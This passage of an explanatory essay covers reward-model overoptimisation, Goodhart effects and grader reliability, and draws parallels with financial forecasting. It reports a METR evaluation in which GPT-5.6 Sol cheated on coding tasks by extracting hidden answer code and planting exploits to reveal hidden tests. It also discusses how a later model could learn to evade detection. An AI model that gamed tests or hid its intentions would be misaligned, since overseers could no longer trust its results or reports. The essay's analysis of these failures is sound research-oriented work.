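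In their proof, Aouad and colleagues set the proxy equal to the conditional mean of the true reward given the comparisons. The average true reward of the chosen answers then equals their average proxy reward, however hard the program optimises. Similarly, if stock forecasts are correctly shrunk, selecting the stocks with the highest forecasts does not make those forecasts too high on average. Real reward models lack this protection because they are not correct conditional means for the unusual answers that optimisation finds.

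More data of the same kind may not fix this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes overoptimisation to the chat model drifting away from the answers the reward model was trained on, and argues that standard training may miss the best policy even with unlimited data. Developers can collect new preferences on the chat model's latest answers and retrain the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d\ln k$ to the gold score, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

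### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

Benchmarks can fail in a similar way. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

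METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
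| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model could have done without cheating, and counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

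Passing the hidden tests is a good proxy for programming ability as long as a model passes them by doing the task. Exploiting the tests is what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, a form of causal Goodhart. It may also be adversarial Goodhart, depending on whether the model has goals of its own. In 2022, Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that their formulas might not hold for stronger models.

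### What a better decision rule can cure

These cases resemble a poor return forecast to the extent that they can be corrected by changing how someone turns the model's outputs into an answer, without changing its weights. That change is enough to correct the forecast for the asset with a 10% chance of gaining 20%, because the model had the right probabilities and its answer of −1% did not come from exploiting a flaw in its objective.

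A model that has learned to exploit a reward is harder to repair. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that gave high scores to answers containing apologies. If a chat model learns to apologise in every answer, a typical answer from a larger sample will still contain an apology. The developers have to correct the reward and retrain, or return to an earlier version of the model.

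Some forecasters can still be corrected after training. If the BETA reward has made every forecast too large by the same factor, rescaling the forecasts by a slope fitted to past returns will fix this. But if reinforcement learning has made a model output the same number every time it is sampled, no decision rule can recover the uncertainty its samples used to show.

A better decision rule won't always fix a forecaster's errors, even when the forecaster isn't gaming its objective. Qwen3-32B learned in training to extrapolate past returns, and changing this required new data.

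### When models grade other models

A grader can rank answers correctly but score them on the wrong scale, which matters to a developer who wants to report their average quality but not to one who only wants to pick the best answer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant picks the same answers as the true reward. A grader that adds half a point to every score is therefore harmless for best-of-$n$ sampling, but with a pass mark of 4 it will pass answers worth 3.5.

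Choosing answers by their grades also affects how well those grades reflect quality. REAL's best grader for Mistral-7B had a correlation of about 0.68 with the reference scores. If grades and true quality were jointly normal, the highest-graded of 100 answers would be expected to be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in grade but only 1.7 in true quality. It would still be an excellent choice. But the correlation was measured on fixed test sets, and it may be much lower for answers from a model trained against the grader.

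A developer can exploit a grader without changing the model's weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an experiment by Wahi in which changing a prompt raised a score for the quality of a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt led the model to mimic the expected wording but did not make it more precise at identifying defects.

One precaution is to keep a second measure that isn't used for training or selection, and to stop optimizing when the grader's score rises but the second measure doesn't. A second language model may not be independent enough, because it can share the grader's mistakes. Human checks are more useful on the highest-graded answers than on a random sample, because the grader's most damaging errors will be among the answers it selects.

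METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly overtly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR also noted that OpenAI does not train the model against its written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions there. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might become more concerned, because the model could have learned to evade detection. Telling evasion apart from real improvement would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release evaluation doesn't provide.
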